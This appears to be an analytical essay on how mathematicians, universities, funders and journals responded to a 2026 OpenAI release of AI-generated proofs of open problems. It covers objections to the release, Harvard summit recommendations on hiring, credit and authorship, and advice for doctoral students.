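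The statement's most famous sentence, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," is wrong if taken literally about at least some of the problems, because anyone who publishes an open problem invites others to solve it. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg published an open question about quantum computers in 2007, and the model answered it.

According to Aaronson, many people mocked the sentence on social media. He imagined the English mathematician G. H. Hardy putting a similar question to Srinivasa Ramanujan, then an unknown clerk in India: who had asked him to prove all his bizarre identities? The comparison works quite well, because Ramanujan's formulas also came with little explanation and mathematicians spent decades working to understand them, although he did not take away thesis problems in most areas of mathematics overnight.

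The sentence makes more sense as a complaint about the work OpenAI left for other people. Mathematicians had not agreed to spend months checking and explaining these papers, and a student whose thesis problem was among those solved had no choice about being affected.

AHM's second charge was that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's central request to stop testing advanced problems on private models. OpenAI rejected the request but gave a reason. It had also announced the first 100 results eight days before AGMAI published its advice, so following that advice could not have prevented them. The criticism applies better to OpenAI's decision to continue such tests than to the release. AHM's claim that OpenAI showed "total disregard" for scientific norms is also too strong, since the company followed some of AGMAI's other recommendations.

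AHM had a stronger case when it objected to OpenAI's use of AGMAI's reputation. AGMAI is independent of OpenAI, but even Aaronson, who knows the field well, wrote that OpenAI had released the results on the recommendation of "its advisory group".

AHM also rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advances mathematics. Its objection is hard to accept for the theorem on the zeta function, which lets number theorists drop an assumption from many other results. Even if mathematics advances only when people understand it, as AHM could reply, people had begun to understand the new work by 19 October, when Tao published a sketch of the argument about Siegel zeros.

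AHM did not say what counts as working with OpenAI. It could mean taking a job there, advising the company, or just using ChatGPT. A boycott would have done little to prevent the October results, most of which took a single prompt. OpenAI needs mathematicians more for finding missing citations, improving the papers and judging whether a formal theorem states the intended result. If they all refused, the company would lose credibility, but its next papers would probably be worse. Other AI companies could continue as before. Refusing is a reasonable personal choice, but unlikely to change much unless most mathematicians join in and apply the same rule to OpenAI's competitors.

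### The case for using the results

Aaronson called it "totally untenable" to insist that nobody should use AI to solve mathematicians' open problems. He argued that:

- this would protect some mathematicians' careers, but nobody had shown how it would benefit the public
- mathematical problems are there for anyone to solve, including a hated corporation
- nobody could enforce such a rule once ordinary subscribers had models this strong

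The last argument is the most convincing, given how soon Alpöge matched some of OpenAI's August results. The first is too hasty, because mathematicians have a reason to worry about careers that matters to the public. In his contribution to Proofs and Prompts, Henry Bradford pointed out that becoming good enough to contribute to mathematics takes a lot of time and effort, and he feared that bright young people would no longer have the incentive. If he is right, society could have too few people able to understand the many proofs available.

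Aaronson wanted mathematicians and computer scientists to pressure the companies, especially over the pace of AI progress and the risk of a catastrophe, and he was not defending the companies' conduct.

The day before the release, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT had made a more practical case in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026). They suggest that mathematicians use AI to repair and formalize existing papers and to explore new subjects. They also want people to interpret AI-generated results and combine them into a larger picture. For example, a group theorist could study the proofs about Thompson's group F and the Boone–Higman conjecture together and look for a shared method.

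*Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for the Netherlands, uses Tao's distinction between scarce and abundant proofs. For most of the history of mathematics, proofs were scarce, so journals, prizes and careers rewarded people for finding them. Tao thinks mathematics is entering an era of "proof abundance", in which explaining a result and exploring the mathematics around it become more important.

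### The Harvard summit

The 32 mathematicians at Harvard's October summit tried to turn this idea into rules that departments could use. Their five working groups covered evaluating and publishing research, coordinated action, open-source tools, formalization, and collaboration with AI labs. Harvard CMSA published their recommendations, including these:

| Subject | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Hiring | Consider explanatory videos, statements about communication and other evidence of mathematical ability besides research articles |
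| Credit | Reward good questions, clear explanations, formalization and shared resources as well as new theorems |
| Authorship | In large groups, specify who did what, as laboratory scientists do |
| Publication | Build curated repositories and accept databases, interactive work and exposition |
| Formal libraries | Let experts in each subject guide their construction, and use formal proof to supplement existing practice |
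| AI labs | Form lasting partnerships, guided by mathematicians, that put people and especially trainees first |

The biggest change the summit's participants want is for mathematicians to stop placing the most value on the first proof of a result, particularly when an AI can produce the argument with little human work. Suppose a doctoral student has spent three years on a problem and proved an important special case, but a model solves the whole problem before the student publishes. Under the usual custom, the special case would lose most of its value. The participants want departments to recognize the expertise that the student gained. They would also give credit to someone who turned the model's proof into a readable paper.

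They also suggested that departments might temporarily accept research statements that leave out future research. These statements normally describe the problems an applicant hopes to solve over the next few years, but applicants can no longer be confident that those problems will still be open by the time the job starts.

The participants were stricter about authorship. They said that when a paper does not clearly divide its authors' roles, the authors should together understand it in detail and take responsibility for its claims, even if a computer has checked the proof. Most of OpenAI's October manuscripts would not meet this standard.

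The report's advice on hiring is specific enough for departments to start using, but they don't have to follow it. The participants admitted that many of the changes could mean more work for faculty, at least for a while. A hiring committee can count papers in a few minutes, but judging whether somebody has explained a difficult proof well takes much longer.

Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to rely even less on papers when judging people, and more on talks, discussions, oral examinations and joint work. These are good ways to find out whether somebody understands a subject, but talking to 300 applicants for an hour each would take one person more than seven weeks of full-time work. Confident speakers would also have an advantage that has little to do with mathematics.

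Mathematicians may not easily give up being first to prove a result. On the MIT panel, Bryna Kra of Northwestern University argued that it shouldn't matter who is first. Hopkins replied that people would still want to be pioneers. Kra thought they could be pioneers in other ways, such as explaining how a proof came about.

### Advice for students

Harvard held a separate meeting about doctoral training on 17 and 18 September, a few days before OpenAI announced its 100 results. Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) lists 24 participants, including Wood and Ravi Vakil of AGMAI. They heard from a panel of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, then wrote recommendations for departments to discuss.

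Etingof and Gerovitch emphasize deep understanding, judgment and communication over the number of papers a student publishes. This is sensible advice for learning mathematics, but risky for a student to follow alone. Someone who spends a year explaining an AI-generated proof will struggle to get a job if hiring committees still want original theorems. Departments therefore have to change their hiring criteria before students can safely follow the advice. Bradford similarly called on mathematicians to agree on a realistic path for young scholars.

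Students don't agree to use AI just by choosing mathematics. Participants in the October summit wanted to preserve ways of contributing that don't depend on AI. Etingof and Gerovitch respect mathematicians who avoid AI, whom they call "AI-vegan".

### Funders, journals and governments

Funders have responded fastest. Anthropic matched OpenAI's $5 million pledge to the Simons Foundation's effort with a combination of money, computing power and access to Claude, according to 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. If so, the remaining $5 million of the $15 million in the article's title comes from the foundation.

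On 19 October the Simons Foundation also invited applications for a separate programme, described in *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026). The deadline was 1 December, so this money will probably not affect anyone's work until 2027.

Some institutions are building their own tools. On 7 October, Caltech (2026) announced a platform it is developing with the mathematics institute AIM to help mathematicians organize and combine their work. The project must have started before OpenAI's release, which came only a day before the announcement.

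Journals and mathematical societies have been slower to respond. There is no clear public sign that any major journal has changed its rules because of the October release. The Harvard participants recommended new forms of publication but left a fuller discussion to a possible later summit. Until journals decide how to treat human-written explanations of AI proofs, people who write them may have trouble publishing them as research.

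Mathematicians also want a say in government plans for AI. Hofer (2026), in *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?*, recalls hearing that Japan joined the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission on condition that AI for mathematics be a priority. Hofer, an emeritus professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, wondered why anyone had needed to insist. He fears that if officials expect AI to do all the mathematics, even mistakenly, they will consult mathematicians only after making the important decisions.

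### Expectations of AI

The release also surprised people who already expected rapid progress. Wu had expected such a day, but perhaps a year later. Tim Santens, who had regarded the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as science fiction, concluded that mathematical research would have to undergo "a massive transformation". Just before the release, Etingof and Gerovitch had written that nobody knew how far the trend would go, though they saw good reasons to expect it to continue. They thought mathematicians could not return to the old way of working even if AI stopped improving immediately.

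Nicholas Williams's point about conjectures is the main reason for caution about what comes next. The October results show that a model can solve many problems that people have already stated precisely. They provide much less evidence about whether it can identify new questions worth asking, because OpenAI supplied the problems.
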